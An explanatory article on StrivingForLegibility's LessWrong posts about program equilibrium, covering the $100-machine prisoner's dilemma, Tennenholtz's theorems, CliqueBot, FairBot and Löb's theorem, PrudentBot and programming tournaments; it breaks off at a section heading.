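# StrivingForLegibility on program equilibrium and cooperation conditional on source code

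## What changes when players submit programs that read each other's code?

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs' source code before it acts. Two players in such a game can settle on cooperation even when each would do better by betraying the other if they were choosing in person. StrivingForLegibility, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong (a web forum for essays on rationality and AI), explained and built on the idea in posts from December 2023 and January 2024.

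StrivingForLegibility starts from the problem that sensible people who agree on the best outcome for the group may each have a private reason to act in a way that spoils it, leaving them with an outcome they all like less. The author argues that software can solve this problem if each person delegates the decision to a program that is "legible", the author's term for a system others can reason about accurately. The programs can then make their cooperation depend on one another's, so nobody has to risk being the only one who cooperates.

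StrivingForLegibility's posts belong to an 18-part sequence, *Delegative Decision Theory*, about what sorts of software people should trust with their decisions. In classical game theory, a rational agent always picks the option that is best by its own preferences, however hard that option is to find. If such an agent were offered a prize for correctly answering whether a given computer program will ever stop running, it would have to be right every time, but no algorithm can be right about every program. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, the opening post, concludes that any decision rule a computer can run must choose wrongly in some situations. It ends by asking which program a rational agent would pick if it had to delegate. A commenter pointed to Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, which sorts notions of optimal choice by how nearly a computer can approach them,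 and StrivingForLegibility agreed that it makes sense to look for ideals that real programs can approximate.

The author also has a safety motive. They think the dangerous systems are those that want things and are good at getting them, and would rather build software that carries out a decision rule without caring about anything, as a network router does.

### The $100 machine

StrivingForLegibility's standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. (The author spells it "Prisoners' Dilemma" to present it as a predicament the players share.) The author's favourite version comes from Nicky Case, a maker of interactive explanations. Alice and Bob each stand in front of a machine. If Alice puts $100 into hers, $200 comes out of Bob's, and vice versa. Each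 chooses without knowing what the other has chosen. Paying counts as cooperating and keeping the money as defecting. The table gives both players' results in dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Bob pays | Bob keeps his money |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice pays** | (100, 100) | (−100, 200) |
| **Alice keeps her money** | (200, −100) | (0, 0) |

If Bob pays, Alice gains $100 by paying too and $200 by keeping her money. If Bob keeps his money, she loses $100 by paying and breaks even by not paying. Either way she is $100 better off keeping her money, because she gets nothing back from her own machine. Game theorists say that defection dominates. The same holds for Bob, so both keep their money and gain nothing, when they could have gained $100 each.

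A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switched to paying would go from 0 to −100. Mutual cooperation is not, since either player could go from 100 to 200 by defecting. The outcomes where only one player pays aren't equilibria either, since that player would gain by not paying. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though it gives each player 0 and mutual cooperation would give each 100.

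The dollar amounts matter less than their order. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the paper on which the field builds, Moshe Tennenholtz writes this order as *c* > *a* > *d* > *b*. Each player gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect, while a lone defector gets *c* and a lone cooperator gets *b*. For the machines, these are 200 > 100 > 0 > −100. In Tennenholtz's own example, two programmers decide whether to open their disk space to public use, and each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed.

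*Counterfactual Mechanism Networks* notes that finding the best outcome takes no effort here. The hard part is changing the players' incentives so that they reach it. Repeating the game does not do this by itself. If both players paid in every one of 100 rounds, each would get $10,000. But if both know which round is the last, neither can reward or punish the other afterward, so both keep their money in that round. Knowing this, they also keep it in round 99, and so on back to the first round.

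People do sometimes escape by gambling on trust. StrivingForLegibility calculates that Bob can justify an opening payment if he sees at least a 1 per cent chance that Alice will reciprocate throughout, since he is risking $100 for a possible $10,000 (this assumes that an extra dollar is worth about the same to him however many he has). He may still lose the $100. Programs interest the author because they could check whether the other player will reciprocate, which Bob can only gamble on.

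### From moves to programs

In an open-source game, or program game, Alice and Bob each submit a program instead of choosing directly whether to pay. Each program receives the source code of both programs, runs, and outputs a move. The machines then pay out on those moves exactly as before. "Open-source" here means only that the programs can see each other's code, and has nothing to do with software licences.

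Tennenholtz traces the possibility to an observation John von Neumann made in the 1940s, in an early description of how a computer should work, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or any other program can read and compare. To keep the game well defined, every program must finish and name a move whatever the others contain, so Tennenholtz uses a simple programming language without loops, which guarantees that programs halt. A player who submits a faulty program gets a payoff worse than any in the original game. If the original game allows players to randomise, a program may also output probabilities, such as a one-half chance of paying.

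The formal definition applies to any game G with n players. Write PROGᵢ(G) for the set of programs open to player i, and p = (p₁, …, pₙ) for a list with one program from each player. Running the programs in p gives every player a move, or probabilities over moves, and therefore gives player i an expected payoff, Uᵢ(p). The list p is a program equilibrium if, for every player i, there is no other program p′ᵢ in PROGᵢ(G) for which

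Uᵢ(p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, p′ᵢ, pᵢ₊₁, …, pₙ) > Uᵢ(p).

In a program equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program while the other programs stay the same. This is Nash equilibrium with programs in place of moves.

The new game contains the original one. If Alice and Bob could submit only the two simplest programs, one that always pays and one that never does, their choices would give the same four results as in the table. But they can also submit programs whose move depends on the other program's code.

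That alters what it means to change only one's own choice. Suppose both players are paying. In the original game, Alice can switch to keeping her money while Bob's move stays the same, and she gains $100. In the program game, she has to switch programs. Bob's program stays the same, but his move may change because his program reads the one she submits. If Bob wrote it to pay only a partner that will pay, it now keeps his money, and Alice goes from $100 to $0. Her preferences and the machines are the same as before, but she can no longer change her own move and be sure that his will stay the same.

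StrivingForLegibility describes the difference as one of information. When two people choose simultaneously in the game theorist's sense, neither choice can depend on the other, and when they choose in sequence, only the second can depend on the first. When programs read each other, each tries to make its output depend on the other's, which the author calls a "strategic time loop". They distinguish this from Nash equilibrium, which can look similar. Players at an ordinary Nash equilibrium would not want to change their choices if they learned what the others had done, but they choose without learning it. A program in an open-source game can work out what the other will do and act on the answer.

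### More equilibria than before

StrivingForLegibility claims that programs can reproduce every Nash equilibrium of the original game. Each player can submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays that player's part of the equilibrium. Since none of these programs reacts to the others, a player who submits a different one can change only their own move, and by the definition of Nash equilibrium that brings no gain. The programs therefore form a program equilibrium that leads to the same play.

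The reverse does not hold, which is why the concept is useful. Some program equilibria lead to play that is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. StrivingForLegibility's example is a pair of FairBots. A FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots both pay, and each player takes home $100. Tennenholtz had reached the same outcome with a cruder program that cooperates if the two programs' texts match.

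This cooperation has to be conditional. Two programs that always pay also produce (100, 100), but they are not in equilibrium, because Alice can switch to one that never pays and collect 200 while the other program still pays. Two programs that never pay are still in equilibrium when code is readable, by the argument just given for reproducing Nash equilibria, and no program can earn more than 0 against one that never pays. Readable code allows mutual cooperation to be stable too, but whether the players reach it depends on which programs they submit.

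### The posts and their reception

Ten posts in the sequence discuss games between programs or give background for them. The dates come from *Open Source Game Theory*, LessWrong's index page for the subject.

- 21 December 2023, *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*: no program chooses rationally in every case, which leaves the question of which program to trust.
- 29 December 2023, *Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes*: an introduction to program equilibrium, and to programs that each check that the others will do their part of a joint plan before doing their own.
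- 4 January 2024, *Best-Responding Is Not Always the Best Response*: a program offered one cent out of $100 should sometimes refuse, because its readiness to refuse gives others a reason to make fair offers.
- 4 January 2024, *Using Threats to Achieve Socially Optimal Outcomes*: an attempt to extend that rule from bargaining to two-player games in general.
- 18 January 2024, *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*: the account of information running both ways between programs.
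- 19 January 2024, *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy*: a program can make its demands in one game depend on what its counterpart would have done in another, even one that the two never play.
- 19 January 2024, *Legibility Makes Logical Line-Of-Sight Transitive*: a program that can reason about a second program can reason through it about a third.
- 26 January 2024, *Incorporating Mechanism Design Into Decision Theory*: programs can commit themselves by consulting the result of a hypothetical game, such as a negotiation.
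- 26 January 2024, *To Boldly Code*: a worked example in story form, in which AliceBot and BobBot reach a treaty between two civilisations that cannot communicate.
- 30 January 2024, *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks*: agreements stacked on earlier agreements, so that a program might refuse to discuss trade until the other side has committed itself to peace.

The other eight posts in the sequence cover a wider range of topics, including the safety of optimisation and a benchmark for comparing decision theories.

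The ten posts drew few responses on LessWrong, where readers vote posts up or down. They scored between 6 and 41 points and received 14 comments in all, some of them the author's own replies. Six posts received no comments, including the highest-scoring one, the first of the two on logical line of sight. For comparison, a 2013 announcement on the same site of a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs with visible source code has 236 comments.

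One exchange suggests a reason. A reader of *To Boldly Code* reported giving up after two paragraphs, skipping to the end and still not understanding it, and advised the author to explain its purpose at the start. The author replied that they had split it off from the preceding post, and that it shows by example how programs can use a network of hypothetical games to make commitments in any game. The reader answered that putting this summary at the top would resolve the objection. The author conceded that they had been thinking about "cleanness" when orienting the reader mattered more, and the post now opens with a two-sentence summary.

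The index page runs to late August 2026 but lists nothing by StrivingForLegibility after 30 January 2024. Its 2026 entries include several posts by Anthony DiGiovanni on bargaining between AI systems, a long interview with the researcher Caspar Oesterheld about program equilibrium, and a series on FairBot and related programs by another pseudonymous writer, transhumanist_atom_understander. One post in that series scored 73 points.

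## Why does comparing source code make cooperation stable, and why is it fragile?

The simplest conditional cooperator, now called CliqueBot, checks whether the other program is a copy of itself, without working out what that program will do. Tennenholtz writes it as `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP`, where P1 and P2 are the two players' programs and the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting. It always cooperates if the two texts are the same and always defects otherwise. As von Neumann had pointed out, a program is also a file, so the check is no harder than comparing two documents character by character.

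The table shows what happens at the $100 machines if Alice and Bob can each submit a program that always pays, a program that never pays, or CliqueBot. Alice's result comes first.

| | Bob: always pays | Bob: never pays | Bob: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: always pays** | (100, 100) | (−100, 200) | (−100, 200) |
| **Alice: never pays** | (200, −100) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Alice: CliqueBot** | (200, −100) | (0, 0) | (100, 100) |

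Suppose Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs pay and each player gains $100. If Alice submits any other program while Bob's stays the same, the texts no longer match, and his program keeps his money whatever hers does. She then gets $0 if her program also keeps her money, −$100 if it pays, and something in between if it randomises, all of which are worse than $100. The same is true for Bob, so neither gains by switching, and the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. This is Tennenholtz's Theorem 1.

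The proof compares only the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The $200 prize for defecting alone doesn't affect the pair's stability, and neither would a million-dollar prize, because nobody can win such a prize against a CliqueBot.

Two programs that never pay are also an equilibrium. Against the three programs in the table, CliqueBot never earns less than a program that never pays, and it earns more against its own copy. This gives Alice some reason to choose CliqueBot, but it helps her only if Bob submits the same text.

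### What the proof needs

The code that each program reads has to be the code that actually runs. If Alice could display CliqueBot while running a program that never pays, Bob's program would find a match and pay, and she would leave with $200. A LessWrong commenter objected that a real prisoner's dilemma has no trusted third party to vouch for the code, and that without one the "source code" is useless. The objection is right about the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but Theorem 1 concerns a different game, in which somebody or something guarantees the code.

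The output also has to bind the players, or Alice could overrule her program once Bob's had committed him to paying. Both programs have to finish. CliqueBot always does, since it compares two finite files and never runs the other program, and Tennenholtz's ban on loops ensures that its opponents do too. Finally, mutual payment must be worth more than mutual refusal, or a player would lose nothing if the other carried out the threat to defect.

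CliqueBot must also be able to refer to its own text. This is easy in Tennenholtz's language, because the computer supplies each program's text under a name such as P1. In a language without this feature, a programmer can't paste the whole program inside itself, because the result would be longer than what they pasted. A technique called quining solves this problem. The programmer writes a template with a gap in it and stores a copy of the template as data. When the program runs, it fills the gap with a quoted copy of the stored template, which produces the program's full text. It can then compare that text with its opponent's. Kleene's recursion theorem, a basic result about computable functions, guarantees that such self-reference is possible.

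### Who found it first

Others described the program before Tennenholtz. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues credit J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee with earlier versions that used quining, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein also described the idea before 2004. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld told Daniel Filan that the first proposal dates from about 1984 and that he thought others had reinvented it perhaps three times. According to Barasz and colleagues, Tennenholtz's contribution was to treat the choice of program as a game with its own Nash equilibria.

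CliqueBot resembles Douglas Hofstadter's older idea of "superrationality": two equally rational players in the same position should reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. Filan asked whether this idea had inspired CliqueBot, and Oesterheld didn't know. CliqueBot checks that the other program is the same as itself, whereas Hofstadter's players have to assume that they are alike.

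The name "CliqueBot" came from LessWrong. orthonormal's *Decision Theories* (2012), part of a series of posts comparing decision rules as programs, uses "CliqueBots" for programs that cooperate only with their own kind, and orthonormal had evidently used the word before. Barasz and colleagues adopted it two years later.

### Lopsided deals are stable too

Comparing source code can sustain many outcomes besides equal cooperation, with any number of players. If the players can reach a set of payoffs by independently choosing moves, or probabilities over moves, and each player gets at least their minimax value, then some program equilibrium produces those payoffs (Tennenholtz's Theorem 2).

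A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. Suppose Bob pays with probability *q*. Alice's best response is to keep her money, which gives her 200*q* dollars on average. Bob can reduce that to $0 by never paying, so Alice's minimax value is $0, and so is Bob's.

To enforce a deal, all players submit the same program, which contains the whole agreement. It lists each player's agreed move and how the others should punish that player for submitting a different program. When the program runs, it compares the other players' programs with its own. If they all match, it looks up its own player's number and makes that player's agreed move, so players with different roles can submit identical programs. If one differs, it carries out its share of the punishment.

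If Alice always pays and Bob pays with probability 0.6, Alice expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = $20 and Bob expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = $140. Alice may resent this deal, but if she submits any other text, Bob's program stops paying and she gets at most $0. Bob would likewise lose his $140 if he submitted a different text. The deal is therefore an equilibrium, just as the equal one is. Bob could even cut his probability to 0.5, leaving Alice with exactly $0 and himself with $150. If he cut it further, Alice would expect a loss, so she would do better to submit a program that never pays.

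Economists call similar results for repeated games folk theorems. In those games, players punish a betrayal in later rounds, whereas programs that compare source code punish it in the same round because they detect it before anyone has moved.

### One space is enough to break it

CliqueBot defects if the other program's text differs from its own in any way. Oesterheld gives the example of an extra space. He also imagines that one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both players want to cooperate and have written the same rule, but their texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get nothing. If Alice and Bob each picked at random among ten ways of writing the rule, they would match one time in ten and expect $10 each.

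Filan pointed out that having the programs compare behaviour instead of spelling is difficult, because the two versions don't behave identically. Each cooperates with its own copies and defects against copies of the other. They follow the same rule only if "me" can refer to a different program in each.

Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Patrick LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2013 post that announced their paper, adds that cooperation may be the best response to some programs that work quite differently from CliqueBot, yet CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Neither problem contradicts Theorem 1, because an equilibrium only has to withstand one player's change of program, and the theorem assumes that both players began with the same text.

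### Two tournaments

The 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong, which AlexMennen announced that June, matched each pair of programs once. No program played a copy of itself, and entrants were not free to copy one another's code, so a plain CliqueBot would almost certainly have defected in every game. The tournament therefore showed how cruder text checks fare among people who hadn't agreed to submit the same code, but it did not test CliqueBot among people who had.

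They fared badly. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39 with a program that mostly defected. Luck mattered a good deal, since three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's entry averaged 34.95 and dropped to third, behind entries from Quinn (37.08) and selbram (36.15).

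The program in last place, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, looked for particular words in its opponent's code. It cooperated with selbram's program because that code contained the word "quine", and selbram's program defected. It would also have cooperated with a bare program that always defects, because that code contains none of its warning words. Oesterheld remembers the tournament's winner as a program that contained the right words and defected anyway, which fits selbram's program but not Sy's random program. Checking for a word is a reliable way to identify cooperators only if defectors leave it out, and any defector can include it.

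The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a tournament for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, people submitted 62 programs, of which 42 remained after disqualifications. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, so a program could also reward or punish its opponent's earlier moves. The organiser gave every program its own text as well as its opponent's, so nobody needed to write a quine.

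One entry cooperated if the two programs' texts were equal or if the opponent's text didn't contain "Math", which in JavaScript usually signals a random move. It scored about 48, while the average was 59.5 and the program that always defected scored 57. The "Math" check, rather than the equality check, caused the low score, because it made the entry cooperate with almost everyone, including the program that always defected. Another entry cooperated with any program whose text contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate, and scored about 55. Two of its opponents cooperated until the other side defected, but one had a redundant "1 &&" in its code, which happened to create the string "r = 1". This entry would cooperate with that opponent and defect against the other, even though both followed the same rule.

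Multicore's winning program scored 85, one point more than each program would have earned if all had always cooperated. It ran its opponent's code to see how the opponent would react to being betrayed. It also had an identity check, based on entry number, so that it would cooperate with itself. orthonormal had suggested using such a check in much the same way, as one extra rule in a program that reasons about its opponents by other means, but complained that it was an ad hoc exception.

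### Can the players repair it?

One remedy is for the players to agree on a text beforehand. Oesterheld accepts that this will sometimes work, since one player can show the other a program and ask them to submit the same one. Alice doesn't need to trust Bob's promise, because if he agrees and then submits something else, her program defects and she is no worse off than if they had never spoken.

The Manifold results offer some support. Several entrants submitted programs that cooperated only with particular entry numbers, and these helped the leaders, including Multicore, who benefited from four of them without having arranged it. But Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without this help, so recognition by prior arrangement did not decide the win.

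Agreement is harder when people write their programs at different times, never meet, or need the programs to do much more than play one game. Mistakes can also do more harm outside the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stray space costs each player the $100 they would have gained and leaves them where they would have been anyway. In other games, the harshest punishments for a deviator may also hurt the player who carries them out, and a typing error would trigger them just as a betrayal would.

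Players could instead accept more than one text. Barasz and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of approved programs, but somebody has to work out in advance which ones will cooperate in return, and CliqueBot can't evaluate programs that aren't on the list. Before the 2013 tournament, a LessWrong commenter proposed matching only the first 117 characters of each program. Another replied that in some languages later code can change what those characters do, so a defector could include the required opening and then override it. Players who accept a looser match therefore have to check more carefully that the unmatched code can't undo the agreement.

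A commenter on orthonormal's post described a version that limits this problem. Two governments submit programs that are identical except for one blank, where each states how much it will cut emissions in return for any given cut by the other. The programs then carry out the largest cuts consistent with both statements. The governments can want different things, but the rest of their programs must still match.

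Another commenter argued that CliqueBot's strictness is an advantage. They imagined a large population of programs that meet in pairs, where more successful programs spread and small mutations appear. In a population of identical CliqueBots, a mutant gets at most $0 from each CliqueBot it meets, while the CliqueBots get $100 from each other, so the mutant dies out. FairBots, which look for a proof of cooperation, also cooperate with programs that always pay. Those programs can therefore accumulate without being penalized, and the commenter expected defectors to eventually appear and exploit them.

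The argument about CliqueBot is sound, because even if mutants earned the maximum of $200 from one another, they would do worse than the CliqueBots until they made up a third of the population. The forecast for FairBot is less certain. If a fraction *f* of the population are FairBots, a fraction *c* always pay, and the rest defect, a FairBot averages 100(*c* + *f*) dollars and a defector 200*c*, so defectors do better only if the unconditional payers outnumber the FairBots. But the unconditional payers earn less than the FairBots whenever there are any defectors. The predicted collapse therefore requires a long period with hardly any defectors, during which the unconditional payers happen to come to outnumber the FairBots.

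CliqueBot's resistance to mutants also keeps its population from upgrading one member at a time, because the other members punish a corrected or improved version of the program exactly as they punish a cheat.

### What StrivingForLegibility says about identity checks

StrivingForLegibility doesn't present CliqueBot in the posts that introduce program equilibrium. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* uses FairBot as its example and never discusses comparing texts. StrivingForLegibility comes closest to discussing this in a comment under their post on mechanism design, where they quote cousin_it, another LessWrong writer, on the "quining trick". cousin_it claims that AIs with access to each other's code and to shared random bits can use the trick to enforce any correlated play. According to cousin_it, if the AIs agree beforehand that an outcome is good and fair, they can commit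 to it and remain free to play aggressively against anyone who hasn't. cousin_it adds that this leaves the problem of deciding what is fair.

The shared random bits go beyond Tennenholtz's theorem, in which players randomise separately. StrivingForLegibility's example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers meet and one has to give way. The driver who goes first gets 2 and the other gets 1, but both get 0 if they both go or both wait. If a shared coin decides who goes first, each gets 1.5 on average. If they randomise separately and want equal shares, they can average at most 0.75 each, because half the time they make the same choice. At the $100 machines a shared coin adds nothing, since what Alice gains from Bob's payment doesn't depend on whether she pays.

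In the same comment, the author credits the enforcement to a "logical handshake", their own term, and doesn't say that the programs must have identical text. They write that the handshake works as long as the deal is better for each player than their best alternative to an agreement. *Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes*, which they wrote earlier, describes programs that first check whether they rank outcomes for the group in the same way, and only then whether the others will do their part. Two programs could pass both checks without sharing any code.

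## How can programs with different code cooperate?

CliqueBot won't cooperate with a program whose code differs from its own by even a single space, because it checks only whether the code matches. A more robust program would work out what the other program will do. StrivingForLegibility approaches this by considering four ways information can flow between two decisions, A and B.

| Relation | Which decision can depend on which |
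|---|---|
| A   B | Neither can depend on the other (simultaneous choice) |
| A → B | B can depend on A |
| B → A | A can depend on B |
| A ⇄ B | Each can depend on the other (the strategic time loop) |

The arrows show how information flows, regardless of the order in time. StrivingForLegibility's preferred model is compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small modules. Its diagrams can show every relation in the table except the loop. StrivingForLegibility writes that studying loops in this model would require adding a module that acts as a "logical crystal ball" and predicts the other program's output.

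The obvious way for a program to predict another is to run it, but two programs that run each other can loop forever. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that runs the other's and copies its move. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on, so neither outputs a move.

### How two FairBots cooperate

FairBot instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Its proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also encode statements about programs.

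Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Many people expect both to defect, because it seems that neither can go first. *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including Critch, all got this wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell put the question to about 100 computer science students and staff, and about 95 per cent predicted defection after five minutes' discussion.

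The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" looks like something a trustworthy system could prove about any statement. But if it could prove this about "0 = 1", the theorem would give it a proof that 0 = 1. In symbols, with □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ for "the system proves":

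If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, then P."

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this yields a proof of P. Hence □Ψ → □P.
2. By assumption □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
3. But "□Ψ → P" is what Ψ states, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, step 2 gives P.

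Let A be "Alice's FairBot pays" and B be "Bob's FairBot pays". Alice's program pays if B is provable, and Bob's pays if A is provable, so □B → A and □A → B. Any proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). By Löb's theorem, the system proves A ∧ B. Each program can therefore find the proof it searches for, so both pay and each player gains $100. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it.

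The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same source code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument above. Barasz and colleagues point out that one FairBot's axioms could include "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and the other's could include the opposite.

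FairBot also can't be exploited. It pays only after finding a proof that the other program will pay, and if its formal system proves only truths, the other program does pay. Someone who submits a program that keeps its money therefore gets $0 against FairBot, and someone whose program pays gets at most $100. Submitting a second FairBot already gets $100, so no other program does better, and two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

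### Predictions that make themselves true

StrivingForLegibility compares FairBot with two programs that also search for proofs but use them differently. One of them, ContrarianBot, defects if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise cooperates. If it met its own copy and found a proof that the copy would cooperate, both would defect and the proof would be wrong. A system that proves only truths contains no such proof, so the search fails and both cooperate. ContrarianBot therefore cooperates with itself, but its proof system can't prove that it does. StrivingForLegibility calls this an unstable loop, since no prediction the program can make is both provable and correct.

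The two ContrarianBots earn $100 each, but they are not in equilibrium. If Alice switches to a program that never pays, Bob's ContrarianBot finds no proof that her program will pay, so it pays, and she collects $200.

RaifBot defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it, yet two RaifBots defect against each other. The reasoning is the same as for FairBot with the moves swapped. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. As Oesterheld told Filan, nothing in the logic marks cooperation as the good outcome. Two copies of either program make whichever move they try to prove the other will make.

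StrivingForLegibility concludes that a designer can't build one part of a program to form beliefs and another to hold goals, and then give the beliefs no further attention. When several predictions would each come true if the programs acted on them, someone has to specify which one to look for.

When FairBot meets RaifBot, FairBot defects and RaifBot cooperates, so FairBot's owner gets $200 and RaifBot's owner gets −$100. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome in 2022. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. But this argument had a gap, because the proof-checking code doesn't swap the two moves. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closed the gap by specifying a proof system in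 which swapping the labels of the two moves turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.

### Searches that have to stop

FairBot as described so far is not a usable program, because no algorithm can always determine whether a statement has a proof. Critch's version searches only for proofs shorter than some number of characters, *k*, and defects if it finds none. Löb's original theorem doesn't cover such a limit, so Critch proved a version that does. Roughly, suppose the system can prove, for every *k*, that a proof of P(*k*) within *f*(*k*) characters would make P(*k*) true. If *f* grows fast enough, the system can prove P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. When P(*k*) is "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", the theorem implies that the copies cooperate if the limit is large enough. The two players' limits needn't be equal.

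If the limit is too small, FairBot misses some chances to cooperate, including with programs whose code is too tangled to analyse, but it never cooperates with a defector. RaifBot, however, might cooperate with a defector. Critch and colleagues give the example of a ten-character limit, which is too short for any proof that even the simplest defector will defect.

Searching for a proof by trying every possible string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, both would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In practice, it is hard to find a good order without knowing how the other player wrote their program.

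### The crystal ball

StrivingForLegibility proposes a general-purpose module for this work. It takes a program *p* to reason about, an input *i* for that program, and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It returns a proof that *p*(*i*) = *o*, where *o* is as high on the list as logic and the available computing power allow. If it can't find a proof, it returns an error message explaining why. For choices such as amounts of money, two functions replace the list. One determines which outputs are acceptable, and the other rates how good each is.

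Alice could give the module Bob's program as *p*, her own program as *i*, and a list containing only "pays". If her program pays when the module returns a proof and keeps her money when it returns an error, it is FairBot. The preference order matters when the list is longer, because Bob's program may be reasoning about hers at the same time, and more than one outcome could be self-fulfilling.

StrivingForLegibility gives two pieces of evidence that such tools are feasible. First, an algorithm can calculate in polynomial time the outcome of a match between programs like FairBot, whose behaviour is fully described by a formula about provability. Second, in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, software found and patched security flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, builds a formal model of a program and traces its possible paths,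 even without the source code. Cloudflare and the US military have since used it to find thousands of bugs in their own code. But finding a bug takes only one path that goes wrong, and FairBot's task is also harder because the program it analyses may itself be searching for proofs about FairBot.

Computers can now check that kind of reasoning. Duclaux and colleagues formalised games between length-limited proof-searching programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. For every pair of programs in the experiments, the team either proved the outcome or identified the open question on which it depends. But the team proved these outcomes from outside the game, and it calls the search that the programs themselves would have to perform "computationally impractical". Programs therefore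 still have no practical way to predict each other's behaviour by searching for proofs.

Language models may offer a less demanding substitute for proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models predict what programs will do in open-source games, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" of other players' code. A program that relies on a language model could misread another player's code and cooperate with a defector, which a correct proof rules out.

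### Programs that cooperate too easily

FairBot also pays a program that always pays, though it could keep its money and collect $200. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and propose PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. A program that always pays fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable, and it cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

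PrudentBot needs stronger axioms to check whether its opponent defects against a defector. FairBot does so because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector will cooperate, and FairBot would then cooperate too. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this check in a system that adds that consistency as an axiom.

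A version with limited searches faces a related problem. It may have to prove that another program's search of *k* characters fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit in about *k* characters. Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that, with the right parameters, all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches. Critch and colleagues were less sure in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

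Oesterheld doubts that cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is always a mistake. An opponent might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. Filan replies that most things in the world aren't strategic, and a program that cooperated with all of them in case they were would do badly.

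Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program in which the more successful kinds spread. The population reached full cooperation from every randomly chosen starting mix. Sometimes only FairBot survived, but more often it survived alongside unconditional cooperators and a program that imitates "tit for tat". This eases the earlier worry that unconditional cooperators would destabilize a FairBot population, though the simulation didn't keep introducing new mutants.

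### Is there only one FairBot?

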